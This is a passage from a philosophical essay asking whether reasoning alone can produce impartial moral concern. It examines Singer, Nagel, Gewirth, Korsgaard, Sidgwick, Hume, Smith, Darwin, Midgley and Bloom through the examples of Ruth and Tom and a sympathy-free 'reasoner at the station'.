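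In the dispute over the nuts, "because it is mine" failed as a reason because the woman's listeners would not accept it. But "because it is ours" would appeal to them, since they all belong to the group. Singer quotes a biblical law that lets Israelites keep foreigners, but not fellow Israelites, as slaves. He says that one could recommend this law disinterestedly to Israelites, though hardly to Canaanites. An Israelite could accept the law without contradicting himself. He would have learned that "mine" is a poor argument to use on his neighbours, but he need not conclude that it is never a reason.

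Singer's best answer is that people do not keep what they say so separate from what they think. If a man really believes that his interests matter no more than his neighbour's, it would be odd for him to think that this stops being true at the border. That seems right about someone who already has the belief. But logic cannot settle the psychological question of whether arguing with neighbours gives people this belief or only teaches them to talk as if they had it.

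The group that a justification has to satisfy can also grow. Once Canaanites trade with Israelites, they can ask for reasons too. Singer draws on the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American race relations in the years before 1944. Myrdal observed that people who argue in public keep appealing to values that cover all human beings, because everybody shares those values, and then find it embarrassing to hold narrower ones. This is a believable account of how concern spreads among people who have to talk to each other. It doesn't extend to animals, because they cannot ask for a justification, so Singer has to rely on logic alone to include them.

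### Inconsistency as a motive

Even a sound argument for impartiality might leave people unmoved, and Singer largely concedes this. He agrees with Hume that "alone and unaided, reason cannot give rise to action", because action also requires some want or aversion. He notes that some swindlers reason brilliantly. When he wrote, over a million people a year in Britain gave blood, without pay, to strangers who would never know their names. In one large survey, fewer than 2 per cent of donors gave a reason that sounded self-interested. But 94 per cent of the population did not give blood, and Singer does not suppose that they were worse at reasoning than the donors.

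He also grants that a private egoist can be consistent. Such a person makes self-interest his overriding principle and talks about fairness in public because it impresses people. The egoist is a hypocrite but does not contradict himself, since deceiving others is part of his plan.

Singer replies to Hume that reason, like other tools, can change the purposes of the people who use it. People built cars for transport, then discovered that they liked going for a drive. Similarly, people begin to reason impartially in order to justify themselves, then find that they prefer to act on their conclusions. He thinks discomfort at inconsistency motivates them. The psychologist Leon Festinger compared this discomfort to hunger, because people who sense a clash between their beliefs, or between a belief and an action, try to resolve it. According to Singer, we recognise the inconsistency before we feel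 the discomfort, so this motive comes from the ability to reason.

If he is right, a being without affection could still have a motive that leads it towards concern for others. The reasoner at the station probably has something like this motive already, since it would struggle to prove anything if it did not care about contradictions. But a reasoner can also remove an inconsistency without becoming more concerned for others. A man who believes in equality but underpays his cleaner can raise her wages, or he can decide that cleaners don't need much money. Singer accepts that people often choose the easier option.

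The private egoist has no inconsistency to remove. Singer answers that most of us would find constant pretence a strain, because we have too much natural sympathy for others and too many ties to our community to keep it up. He adds that people who pursue only their own pleasure tend not to find it. This seems sound as advice to human beings, but it means that sympathy and social ties, not logic, keep the egoist from living as he pleases. The reasoner has no sympathy or social ties, so it could keep up the pretence without strain.

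### Why evolution has not removed moral insight

People who help strangers when it harms their own interests would seem to leave fewer descendants than people who do not. Singer thinks natural selection would have eliminated such help long ago if it came only from a broad feeling of benevolence. His explanation of why it survives is much the same as the one Colin McGinn had suggested in *Evolution, Animals and the Basis of Morality* (1979). Reasoning is useful for almost everything, from finding food to avoiding danger. If the ability to reason well brings with it the ability to see that strangers' interests matter, selection could not remove the moral insight without also removing the reasoning, and losing the reasoning would hurt people's chances of surviving and reproducing more than helping strangers does.

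Both philosophers acknowledge that this depends on reason and a moral sense being inseparable. McGinn writes that if a species could have reason without a moral sense, the moral sense could be lost through evolution while reason remained. He relies on what he calls the Kantian thesis that rationality implies moral sense. But Kant was writing about pure practical reason, whereas the ability that helps an animal find food and avoid danger is skill in calculating. McGinn would need to show that selection for this skill also produces the kind of reason Kant meant.

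Singer instead supports the premise by saying that anyone who can follow a proof in Euclid can also understand a point of view from which their own interests count for no more than anyone else's, because both take essentially the same ability. That is plausible as a claim about understanding, but natural selection acts on behaviour, and an ancestor who understood the impartial point of view and ignored it would have lost nothing by understanding it. Selection could therefore have left this understanding intact while keeping its influence on behaviour weak. Singer's swindlers suggest that this influence is very weak in some people.

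Singer's better evidence that reasoning can overcome evolutionary pressures is contraception. Millions of people who could afford to bring up more children use it to avoid having them, and the practice shows no sign of dying out. But they are using reason to satisfy a sexual desire that evolution gave them, and Singer admits that this makes the case unlike altruism towards strangers.

A sentimentalist can make a similar argument. The feeling that makes parents respond to their own crying child may also make them respond, less strongly, to other people's children. If so, selection might be unable to remove the response to strangers without damaging parental care, which would be just as harmful. The survival of kindness to strangers is therefore no reason to prefer Singer's explanation to this one.

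### Nagel's argument from prudence

Thomas Nagel, Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard all start their arguments with one person deciding what to do, and a single case can test them all. Ruth and Tom work at neighbouring desks, and both have a bad headache. Ruth has a full packet of aspirin. She is a rational egoist, so she thinks each person has reason to promote only their own good. She takes a tablet. Does she have any reason to give one to Tom, apart from what he might do for her in return?

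In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argues for impartial concern by analogy with prudence. Suppose Ruth buys aspirin on Monday because she expects a headache on Tuesday. She is not in pain on Monday and may not want a tablet then, but she still has a reason to buy the aspirin, because Monday is only one day among others and Tuesday's pain will be just as real. Nagel argues that Ruth is likewise only one person among others, so if it is irrational for her to ignore a headache because it is in the future, it is also irrational to ignore one because it is someone else's.

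Nagel held that any genuine reason can be stated without mentioning whose it is. Ruth's reason is then "someone's head hurts" rather than "*my* head hurts", and this applies to Tom as much as to her. If she refuses to accept it, Nagel thinks she is treating herself as the only real person, which commits her to a form of solipsism, the belief that no mind exists except one's own.

Ruth can reject the step from "I have a reason to relieve my headache" to "everyone has a reason to relieve it". She can agree that Tom is as real as she is, that his head hurts as much as hers, and that this gives *him* a reason to look for an aspirin. Her principle is that each person has reason to relieve their own pain. It doesn't mention her by name, and she applies it to Tom as well, so she isn't a solipsist. According to William Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Nicholas Sturgeon criticised the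 argument so effectively in 1974 that Nagel abandoned it. Thomas tries to revive a revised version.

The comparison with time still poses some difficulty for Ruth. Someone could say on Monday that Tuesday's headache gives a reason only to the person who exists on Tuesday. Most of us would think this foolish, and Ruth needs to explain why the difference between two people matters so much more than the difference between two days. She will say that she is going to *be* the person with the headache on Tuesday, and that she is never going to be Tom. This is a natural answer, though it relies on a view of personal identity that some philosophers reject. The comparison can also persuade only someone who already cares about her own future, which the reasoner at the station might not.

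### Gewirth's argument from agency

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth assumed less, arguing that anyone who acts at all is committed to recognising other people's rights. When Ruth acts, she does so for a purpose she considers worth pursuing. Whatever her purposes are, she needs freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue them, so she must think "I must have freedom and well-being". Gewirth argues that she must then think that other people ought not to take these away from her, and that this amounts to claiming a right to them. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent with purposes. Tom is one too, so she must grant him the same right or contradict herself.

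Ruth has a headache so bad that it gets in the way of nearly everything she wants to do. She thinks "I must get rid of this", and on Gewirth's account that commits her to claiming that nobody may stop her taking her aspirin. She then cannot consistently deny Tom a similar claim against her. Gewirth thought that such rights include help from anyone who can easily give it, so he would expect her to give Tom some aspirin if he had a headache like hers.

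Ruth rejects the step from "I must have this" to "I have a right to this". She can want her aspirin very badly, and fight anyone who tries to take it, without thinking they are doing anything wrong. Similarly, a chess player needs her queen and does all she can to protect it, but she does not believe her opponent has a duty to leave it alone.

Gewirth replies that if Ruth denies that others ought to leave her freedom alone, she must accept that they may take it away, which he thinks contradicts her belief that she must have it. But these beliefs are consistent. The chess player accepts that her opponent may take her queen, in the sense that no rule forbids it, and still defends it. Gewirth could point out that she can always stop playing chess, whereas nobody can stop being an agent and still do anything. This makes Ruth's need for freedom much more serious than the need for a queen, but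 it does not give other people a duty to leave her freedom alone. If the argument had succeeded, it could have applied even to the reasoner at the station, which has at least one purpose, finishing its proof.

### Korsgaard's public reasons

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), agrees that consistency is not enough. It can make Ruth admit that Tom's desires give him reasons, as hers do for her, but it cannot make her treat his reasons as her own. Korsgaard adds that even if it could, this would show only that Ruth owes it to herself to treat Tom well, when the aim was to show that she owes it to him.

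Korsgaard proposes that reasons are public in the way that meanings are. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to share. In his example, someone writes "S" whenever she has a certain sensation that she cannot describe in any other way. Whatever seems to her to be S counts as S, so she can never be wrong, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks it must also be possible to get a reason wrong. If I have a reason to do something, I ought to do it, and I might fail to. She concludes that reasons, like meanings, exist in a space that people share.

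Korsgaard thinks people can give us reasons by speaking to us. Suppose Tom says, "My head is splitting, could I have one of those?" Ruth knows the language, so she cannot hear this as mere noise. She can refuse, but she can't carry on as before, because now she would be ignoring him. She will probably feel that she should offer an excuse. Korsgaard takes this as a sign that Tom has given her a reason, even if she has stronger reasons against it. Korsgaard thinks a cry of pain can do the same, and that this is how animals put us under obligations.

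Ruth might answer that people are just easily swayed by requests. Korsgaard replies with a question from Nagel's book: how would you like it if someone did that to you? Her example is a person tormenting a stranger, but the question would also apply if Ruth had hidden Tom's aspirin for fun. If he did this to her, she would resent it, not just dislike it, and would think that he ought to give the tablets back. She would be treating her objection as a reason for him simply because she is a person, and Tom is a person too.

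The comparison with language does not commit Ruth to impartial concern. *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) sets out the standard criticism that the comparison refutes only someone who thinks a thing is a reason for her just because she believes it is. Ruth doesn't think that. She can be wrong about her own interests, and Tom can correct her, for example by warning her that aspirin will upset her stomach. Her reasons are public in the sense that other people can understand and assess them, but they still concern only her own interests. She can accept that others understand her reasons without accepting that those reasons are also reasons for them.

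The remaining argument, from resentment, works well against ordinary selfish people, since nearly all of them complain when somebody wrongs them. A thorough egoist could be annoyed with a thief, as she might be with a wasp, but she could not think that he had wronged her. She would have to give up resentment along with generosity, which the reasoner would presumably find easy.

Ben-Moshe proposes a repair to Korsgaard's argument that draws on Adam Smith. On his account, when we judge ourselves as a well-informed and impartial spectator would, we come to see other people's points of view as having authority over our own. But he says this holds only for beings that can and want to sympathise with one another. Most humans meet that condition, but the argument needed to produce concern for others in a reasoner that starts without it, and the repair assumes that the reasoner already wants to sympathise.

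### Sidgwick's two principles

Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) lends support to the consistent egoist, even though Sidgwick was a utilitarian. He thought it self-evident that each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, but he found it just as credible that a person has most reason to pursue their own greatest good. If Ruth has one tablet left and Tom's headache is slightly worse than hers, universal benevolence favors giving him the tablet and self-interest favors taking it herself. Sidgwick could not find a rational way to decide between the two principles. He called this the dualism of practical reason, and Andes (2019) notes in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that he left the problem unresolved at the end of his book. His failure to refute egoism deserves to be taken seriously because he would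 have liked to refute it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), tried to use evolutionary theory to settle the conflict between egoism and universal benevolence. Natural selection would favour creatures that put themselves and their relatives first, whether or not they had good reason to. If this explains why egoism seems right to us, we should trust that impression less. Universal benevolence would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so a better explanation of why it seems right is that careful thinkers can see that it is.

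Guy Kahane, in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), gives two objections to using evolutionary explanations to undermine egoism. The first is that evolution may explain why we give priority to ourselves and our families, but probably not rational egoism, the view that we have reason to promote *only* our own good, because a strict egoist would probably have done badly in a small band of hunters. The second, more damaging objection is that the belief that pain is bad has at least as good an evolutionary explanation as any other value judgement, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If such an explanation undermines egoism, it also undermines the belief that another person's pain is bad for them, and universal benevolence then gives us no reason to relieve it.

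De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if every theory of what is good for people has this problem, we can still choose between them using whatever other reasons we had before. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they learn that all their beliefs about him came from brainwashing, they should not go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest. The comparison seems fair, and it leaves the evolutionary argument with little force against egoism.

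Crisp, who once defended a dualism like Sidgwick's, now suggests a different way to avoid it. He imagines one planet where rational beings throw away something valuable for no reason, and another where they give no special weight to their own good and will sacrifice it for others. He finds the first group's rationality much more doubtful. Many people would probably agree, but this shows only that it is not irrational to be unselfish. Ruth never said that Tom's generosity was irrational, and the comparison doesn't explain why it would be irrational for her not to be generous.

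Crisp also questions whether a self lasts through time, as Ruth assumed when she said she would be the person with the headache on Tuesday. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that someone remains the same person over the years only in that their experiences are continuous and connected, and believing this made other people seem less separate from him. But an egoist could accept Parfit's view and still try to make her own series of experiences go as well as possible. Crisp is now more sympathetic to a Buddhist view that there are only moments of consciousness and no self. Egoism would make very little sense on that view, but he acknowledges that talk of actions and reasons would tend to disappear too. We could still say it would be better if Tom's head stopped hurting, but it is unclear whether anyone would have a reason to give him the aspirin.

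Even if the case for impartiality succeeds, people might not act on it. Singer accepts this in his 2011 afterword, where he follows Parfit in separating reasons from motives. He imagines feeling the first signs of toothache just before spending a month on an island with no dentist. Seeing a dentist today would mean an hour of mild discomfort but save him weeks of agony. He says he has a reason to go even if he cares only about the next few hours and has no desire to. Similarly, someone may have a reason to give money to save the lives of distant children but no inclination to do it. Singer wonders whether establishing such a reason achieves much, since the children are no better off if nobody gives.

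## Hume, Darwin and Midgley: moral concern as a product of feeling and social life

If a sound argument for impartiality can leave people unmoved, something besides argument must move them when they do help. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume says that it is always a passion, by which he means any desire, aversion or emotion, however mild. He thought that reason alone could not motivate action, so it could not oppose passion, and virtue could not be the victory of reason over passion that philosophers had long described.

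### Hume's argument that reason moves no one

The argument runs as follows:

1. Reasoning takes two forms. We can work out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or we can learn from experience what causes what.
2. Working out how ideas are related never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debt.
3. Learning what causes what moves us only if we already care about the cause or the effect.
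4. So reasoning alone never moves anyone to act.
5. Only a push in the opposite direction can hold back a passion, and anything able to push against a passion could also move us when no passion stood in its way.
6. So reasoning alone cannot hold back a passion either.

Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The reasoner at the station knows that a phone call would bring help, which would end the man's pain. According to the third step, this knowledge will make it call only if it already wants his pain to end or wants something else the call would bring about.

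A Kantian will object to the first step of Hume's argument. Kant thought that reason also tests the principles we act on, and Hume does not show that reason does only the two things he lists. But it is hard to find a case in which someone reaches a new aim by reasoning without relying on an aim he already had. Even the prosperous man in Kant's example gives up his policy of never helping others because it conflicts with ends he already has. Singer accepts Hume's conclusion and replies only that reasoning can give people new wants, such as a dislike of inconsistency.

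Hume also argues that a passion cannot be true or false, because it does not represent anything. We can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. If I long for a fruit because I think it is delicious, and you convince me that it isn't, I stop wanting it. But without such a mistake, Hume says it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

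This example has made Hume look like a defender of selfishness, but in the next sentence he says that choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness is not contrary to reason either. If he is right, an egoist has no better claim to be rational than a saint. He adds that even knowingly preferring one's own lesser good is not contrary to reason. When Nagel compared other people to one's own future, he assumed that ignoring tomorrow's headache is irrational, which Hume would not have accepted.

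Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is hard to believe. He says that his anger refers to other things no more than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall, but people are usually angry *with* someone *about* something. He could make do with the weaker claim that a belief is wrong if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is only unsatisfied. A man who would let the world end to save his finger has an appalling desire, but the desire doesn't misdescribe anything.

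Hume still has to explain why so many people think that reason moves them. He says that some passions, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we notice them mainly by what they make us do. Reasoning is calm too, so we mistake these passions for it. This fits a father who gets up at three in the morning to feed a baby and is aware only of being tired. But it also makes the theory rather hard to refute. Kant's cold man, who helps people without any sympathy for them, looks like a counterexample, though Hume can always credit him with a benevolence too calm for him to notice. To show that this is not just a way of saving the theory, a Humean would need independent evidence of the benevolence, such as a little relief when a stranger whom the cold man could not reach recovers anyway.

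### Sympathy and its bias

Passions can be entirely selfish, so Hume also needs to explain how other people's feelings affect us. He calls the process sympathy, although what he describes in *Of the love of fame* is closer to affective empathy. When I see a man's face and hear him groan, I infer that he is in pain, but at first I have only an idea of his pain. Hume thinks that ideas differ from feelings only in being fainter, and that an idea can become vivid enough to turn into the feeling itself, as when people make themselves ill by thinking about an illness. My awareness of myself is always very vivid, and some of its vividness spreads to whatever is connected with me. The man is a human being like me and is right in front of me, so my idea of his pain becomes more vivid until I feel pain too.

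Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, compares people to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves, the rest move too. He says that watching a surgeon lay out bandages and heat irons would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began.

The reasoner would infer pain from groans faster than anyone, but its idea of the pain would not lead to any feeling, and more intelligence would not change that. On Hume's theory, it may not even have the idea. He holds that we copy all our ideas from earlier feelings, so a being that had never felt pain could know how people with kidney stones behave, and how much they will pay to be rid of them, without having any idea what the pain is like.

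The same mechanism makes sympathy partial. Any tie between two people, such as family, acquaintance, a shared language or being nearby, gives each a livelier idea of what the other feels. Hume noticed that men from good families who lose their money often move away and take menial jobs among strangers. They meet with contempt in either place, but it hurts less away from home because their relatives are far off and their neighbours are strangers, whereas at home the same people are both relatives and neighbours.

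Hume considers an objection to his own account based on this partiality. We sympathise more with our compatriots than with foreigners, yet we think a good character as admirable in China as in England. If approval came from sympathy, it should fade with distance as sympathy does.

Hume answers that we correct for distance when we judge people. Our position keeps changing, and a stranger today may be a friend next year. If each of us praised and blamed people only as they affected us at the moment, we would constantly contradict each other and could hardly hold a conversation. We therefore adopt "general points of view", setting aside our own connection with a person and sympathising with those who have dealings with them. Suppose my sister walks past the man on the steps. To judge her this way, I ignore that she is my sister and consider how someone like her affects the people she meets,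 including him. Hume compares this with judging a face twenty paces away. The face gives us less pleasure than it would close up, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful.

Hume says experience teaches us to correct our feelings, or at least our language when the feelings are too stubborn to change. He feels more affection for his diligent servant than for the Marcus Brutus of the history books, but he would not call the servant the better man. He also thinks people rarely love what is far away and of no benefit to them. A person could agree that a famine abroad is as bad as one at home, yet donate only to relief at home.

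### Smith's earthquake

Adam Smith, a friend of Hume's, thought that this kind of correction could do more than tidy up our language. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (Econlib edition), he imagines that an earthquake swallows the whole of China. A humane European who hears the news expresses sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps wonders about the effect on trade, and then sleeps soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night. Yet Smith says there has never been a villain who would let a hundred million people die to save his finger, even if he never had to see them. Smith may have thought too well of people, but most would certainly refuse, even though losing the finger would upset them more.

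Smith does not think benevolence is strong enough to explain the choice. He says we have learned to look at our own interests as an impartial spectator would. This spectator is an imagined third person who is well informed and has no special tie to anyone involved. Smith again compares this to eyesight. From where he sits writing, the woods and mountains outside seem to take up less space than his room. To judge their real size, he has to imagine viewing both from about the same distance.

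Reasoning alone does not make the correction, although the comparison with a mountain suggests that it does. We can work out a mountain's size because it has one to discover, but the reasoner gives everyone's pain a weight of zero and would do so from any position. Smith's spectator is unbiased, but he still has human sympathies.

Smith names both reason and feeling. He says that "reason, principle, conscience" holds the man back by reminding him that he is only one of a multitude and no better than the rest. A few sentences later, he says the motive is a kind of love for what is honourable and for the dignity of our own characters. So the man may need reasoning to see that his finger is a small thing, and something more like pride to act on it.

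Smith distinguishes the wish for praise from the wish to deserve it. Applause gives us little comfort when we know it is for something we did not do. Smith can therefore answer the objection that a man who spares China out of pride is thinking about himself. The man would despise himself for sacrificing the people of China to save his finger only if he already thought they counted.

Hume tries harder to explain moral concern without reason. He thinks that when people say reason requires them to be impartial, they are describing a calm passion based on a distant view. This is plausible as an account of their motive, but less plausible as an account of how they correct their partiality. Someone who weeps for one stranger and ignores another in the same state may feel uneasy when a friend points this out, and her unease is a response to the inconsistency, not to anybody's pain. Hume explains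 such corrections by our need to talk to each other on reasonable terms, but she might feel uneasy even if she had noticed the inconsistency on her own. Reasoning does seem to extend her concern from the first stranger to the second, but only if the first moved her.

### Darwin's account of conscience

Hume took it for granted that people have sympathy. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), asked how they came to have it. He quoted Kant's question about where duty comes from and remarked that, as far as he knew, nobody had approached it exclusively from the perspective of natural history. He thought it highly probable that any animal "endowed with well-marked social instincts" would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as a human's.

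Darwin's social instincts are inborn tendencies to enjoy company, feel sympathy and help one's fellows. He includes the affection between parents and their young, and suggests that the pleasure animals take in company probably grew out of it. Natural selection strengthened these tendencies, because animals that kept together escaped more dangers and communities with many sympathetic members raised more offspring. Darwin rejected the view, which he found in Smith, that sympathy comes from remembering our own pains. If it did, the sight of any sufferer would affect us, whereas we feel far more for someone we love. Hume's account explains this difference better, because it allows personal ties to make the idea of another's pain more vivid.

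Darwin uses migrating birds to show how the social instincts might turn into a conscience. Swallows and martins tend their nestlings devotedly, but late in the autumn the urge to migrate is so strong that they often leave them to die. Over two years, an observer named Blackwall examined 36 nests at that time of year and found dead young in twelve and abandoned eggs in eight more. While the mother is feeding her brood, her maternal instinct is probably stronger than the urge to migrate. But that urge persists all day, and at some moment when her young are out of sight, she leaves. Darwin imagines her arriving in the south, no longer feeling the urge. If her mind were as active as ours, she could not stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger in the north, and she would feel agonizing remorse.

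Darwin thought conscience arises when people act on a brief desire that conflicts with their lasting social feelings. Suppose a hungry man steals food from a companion because his hunger is, at that moment, stronger than his sympathy. An hour later he can scarcely recall the hunger, but he still feels sympathy for his companions and wants their good opinion. He keeps remembering what he did, and when he compares the faint memory of hunger with what he feels now, he is miserable and resolves to behave differently. Language strengthens conscience by letting the community tell him what it expects, and habit eventually allows him to resist temptation without a struggle.

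Intelligence lets us remember and compare, but the social instincts make the comparison painful. Darwin says that a man without any trace of them would be "an unnatural monster". If a man lacks sympathy, and his bad desires seem just as strong in hindsight, only fear of punishment and concern for his own long-term interests will restrain him. A reasoner with a perfect memory but no social instincts could list everyone it had failed to help without feeling any regret. Darwin thought that tigers feel sympathy for their own young but for no other animal, so a highly intelligent tiger might feel remorse over neglecting a cub but over nothing else.

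Vincent di Norcia, in *Darwin On Moral Intelligence* (2009), objects that memory and reflection are not enough even for a social animal. To live well with others, it must also read their gestures, learn their customs, negotiate with them and make peace after quarrels. This objection adds to Darwin's account rather than rejecting it, but it does suggest that Darwin was wrong to write as if intellect were a single quantity that only had to reach the human level. An animal could remember very well what it had done and still be unable to tell how its companions felt about it.

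A more serious difficulty is that sympathy isn't the only feeling that lasts. In a footnote, Darwin concedes that hatred may be more persistent than any other feeling, and that an early conscience would probably have reproached a man for *failing* to take revenge. He repeats a story told by a magistrate in Western Australia, who had an Aboriginal man on his farm. The man's wife had died of disease, and he believed he owed it to her to kill a woman from a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with life in prison if he did. For months the man could not eat or rest, and he grew very thin. Then he disappeared for over a year and came back in excellent health, and another of his wives said he had carried out the killing. The story is third-hand, and colonial magistrates were poor judges of the people they ruled. But if it is true, the man showed the symptoms of a bad conscience and relieved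 them by killing someone who had never harmed him. On Darwin's account, a conscience can work without giving strangers any weight.

### What a clever bee would think

Darwin says that intelligence would not lead every social animal to the same morality. If people grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, he writes, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These people would still have a conscience, because they would feel torn between lasting and passing impulses and regret following the wrong one.

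Reviewing Darwin's argument about bees in 1872, Sidgwick was sure that a superior bee would "aspire to a milder solution" of its population problem. This is a moral rationalist view, since it assumes that intelligence would make the bees kinder. Darwin answered that human beings had often dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, so he saw no reason to expect anything milder from bees. But his evidence came from peoples he called savages and considered poor reasoners, so Sidgwick could have replied that they were not comparable to the superior bees he had in mind.

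How a superior bee would use its intelligence depends on what it wants. If it had a little sympathy for its brothers, it might discover how to raise fewer drones, or find them something useful to do. Without sympathy, it would prefer a milder method only if that method was also more efficient. Sidgwick's prediction is reasonable for bees that already have some kindness, but Darwin had described bees whose strongest social instincts led them to kill. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that human virtue would end if people came to accept Darwin's theory. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue depended on so little.

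Darwin was optimistic that human sympathy would widen. He thought that as small tribes join to form nations, each person would need only "the simplest reason" to see that he should extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he has never met. After that, only an artificial barrier keeps him from extending them to people of every nation. Concern for animals comes last. Darwin doubted that the social instincts alone would ever have led anyone to love his enemies, and thought that this also took reasoning, instruction and the love or fear of God.

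Darwin gives reason a larger role than one might expect from a sentimentalist, and he does not say why the simplest reasoning should lead people to extend their sympathy to strangers. Singer would say that people who reason about it find that "he is one of my tribe" is no better a reason for favouring someone than "he is my brother". Hume would more likely say that strangers who share a market and a government come to seem less strange. The second explanation fits Darwin's remark that differences in appearance and habits delay this extension of sympathy for a very long time, since such differences should not slow down someone who is following an argument.

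### Midgley on cleverness and integration

In Darwin's example, a thief regrets stealing because his sympathy outlasts his hunger. But some grudges outlast friendships, so a feeling does not deserve to be obeyed just because it lasts. The British philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought Darwin's writing on conscience had received far too little attention, developed an account that can deal with this problem.

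Midgley starts from the idea that "rational" means more than "good at reasoning". Ellie Robson (2023) explains in *Mary Midgley's Beast and man* that Midgley's 1978 book divides rationality into two elements, cleverness and integration, and that a rational creature needs both. Cleverness is calculating power of the sort that intelligence tests measure. Integration means having a character and acting as a whole, with "a firm and effective priority system".

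A man could be brilliant at getting whatever he wants at the moment without having settled which of his aims should give way to the others. On Monday he persuades a bank to lend him money for a restaurant. On Tuesday he spends it on a boat because he now wants to sail to Norway. On Wednesday he sells the boat at a profit to pay for a lawsuit against his brother, and by the weekend he misses his brother and wishes they were friends. Being cleverer would only get him further with each plan before he ruined it. Robson compares Midgley's distinction to Aristotle's distinction between cleverness, which serves good and bad goals equally well, and practical wisdom, which includes knowing which goals are worth pursuing.

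The man with the boat is in trouble because he wants many things. The reasoner at the station puts finishing its proof before everything else. It seems to have a very firm order of priorities, so it could be clever and integrated and still leave the sick man where he is. Midgley would answer that an order of priorities has to suit the kind of creature that lives by it. Human nature, as she describes it, includes a strong and special affection for our children, loyalty, friendship and a wish for deep and lasting relationships. A person who arranged his life as if he had none of these would neglect a large part of himself. This is a good answer for human beings, but the reasoner has no such needs. Midgley's account shows why human reason cannot do without affection, not that every kind of mind would need it.

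Midgley returned to Darwin's swallows in *The Ethical Primate* (1994), which Ralph Blumenau reviewed in *Ethics and Evolution* (1996). She says the maternal feeling is weaker than the urge to migrate at any one moment, but is more persistent and "lies deeper in the character". The swallow does not notice the conflict. A creature that does notice has to decide which motive should come first, or it will act on whichever impulse is strongest at the time. Midgley thinks people have moral codes to settle such priorities. On this view, more intelligence makes morality more necessary, because a creature that remembers and foresees more will find more conflicts among its motives. In *The Solitary Self* (2010), she describes our memories as "active, interfering commentators" that remind us of things we would rather forget and keep other people constantly in our minds.

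Midgley's account improves on Darwin's because how long a feeling lasts no longer decides whether to act on it. Someone who has nursed a grudge for thirty years can ask what it has done to the rest of his life and whether he wants to go on living for it. He might still answer yes. Midgley can reply that living for a grudge is bad for a creature that also needs friends. That is usually true, but some people hold grudges without losing their friends.

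Midgley ranks neither thought nor feeling above the other. She says Kant took an emotional background for granted without noticing it. Blumenau replies that Kant knew feelings give moral principles their strength, and Kant's list of moral endowments supports Blumenau on this point. But Kant tied those feelings to our consciousness of the moral law, whereas Midgley thought we have them because we are social animals.

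Two more recent writers share much of Midgley's view. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), attacked what he called veneer theory, the idea that morality is a thin covering over a selfish nature. He regarded the sympathy and give-and-take he saw among apes as building blocks of human morality, though he did not think apes had all of them. He put more weight than Midgley did on the feelings we share with other animals, and less on the need to choose between them. The philosopher Patricia Churchland, in *Braintrust* (2011), traced concern for others to the brains of mammals. She argued that circuits which once served an animal's care for itself came to serve its care for its young, and then for mates, kin and friends. The Stoics had described much the same progression. Churchland thought the hormone oxytocin played an important part, partly because of research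 on prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. In 2023, however, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues found that prairie voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs. This counts against a simple explanation based on one hormone, but not against her broader claim that caring for others began with caring for young.

### Bloom's case against empathy

Hume and Smith knew that sympathy favours people who are close to us, and they relied on reflection to correct this bias. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that we should rely far less on affective empathy, which he compares to a spotlight that picks out a few people and leaves everyone else in the dark.

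One of his examples is another of Batson's experiments. Volunteers heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of other children who needed it more or had waited longer. Most volunteers who had only learned the facts left her where she was. When Batson asked people to imagine how she felt, most moved her up. They felt for Sheri but not for the children she overtook, because nobody had described those children to them.

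Our empathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering. Bloom describes research in which some people said how much they would give towards a drug that would save one child, and others how much they would give to save eight. The amounts were about the same. A third group, shown the single child's name and photograph, offered more for her than people had offered for the eight. Smith's European, who snores through the destruction of China and its hundred million deaths, is a larger-scale example of the same problem.

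These are good reasons not to let empathy decide who gets a scarce treatment. They count against moral sentimentalism only if sharing people's feelings is the same as caring about them, and it isn't. A mother whose small son is terrified of the dentist can care about him without being terrified herself, and he is probably better off if she isn't. Darwin noticed that a mother can passionately love a peacefully sleeping infant without feeling sympathy for it, since it has no distress to share. Caring about someone means wanting things to go well for them, and it can last for years while shared feelings come and go.

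Bloom makes the same distinction. He recommends compassion and careful thought about what will help. By compassion he means concern for people's welfare that does not involve suffering along with them. He draws on work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer with the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, who found sharing other people's pain exhausting but could keep up a feeling of compassion without strain. Bloom is therefore not defending the reasoner, which has neither compassion nor empathy.

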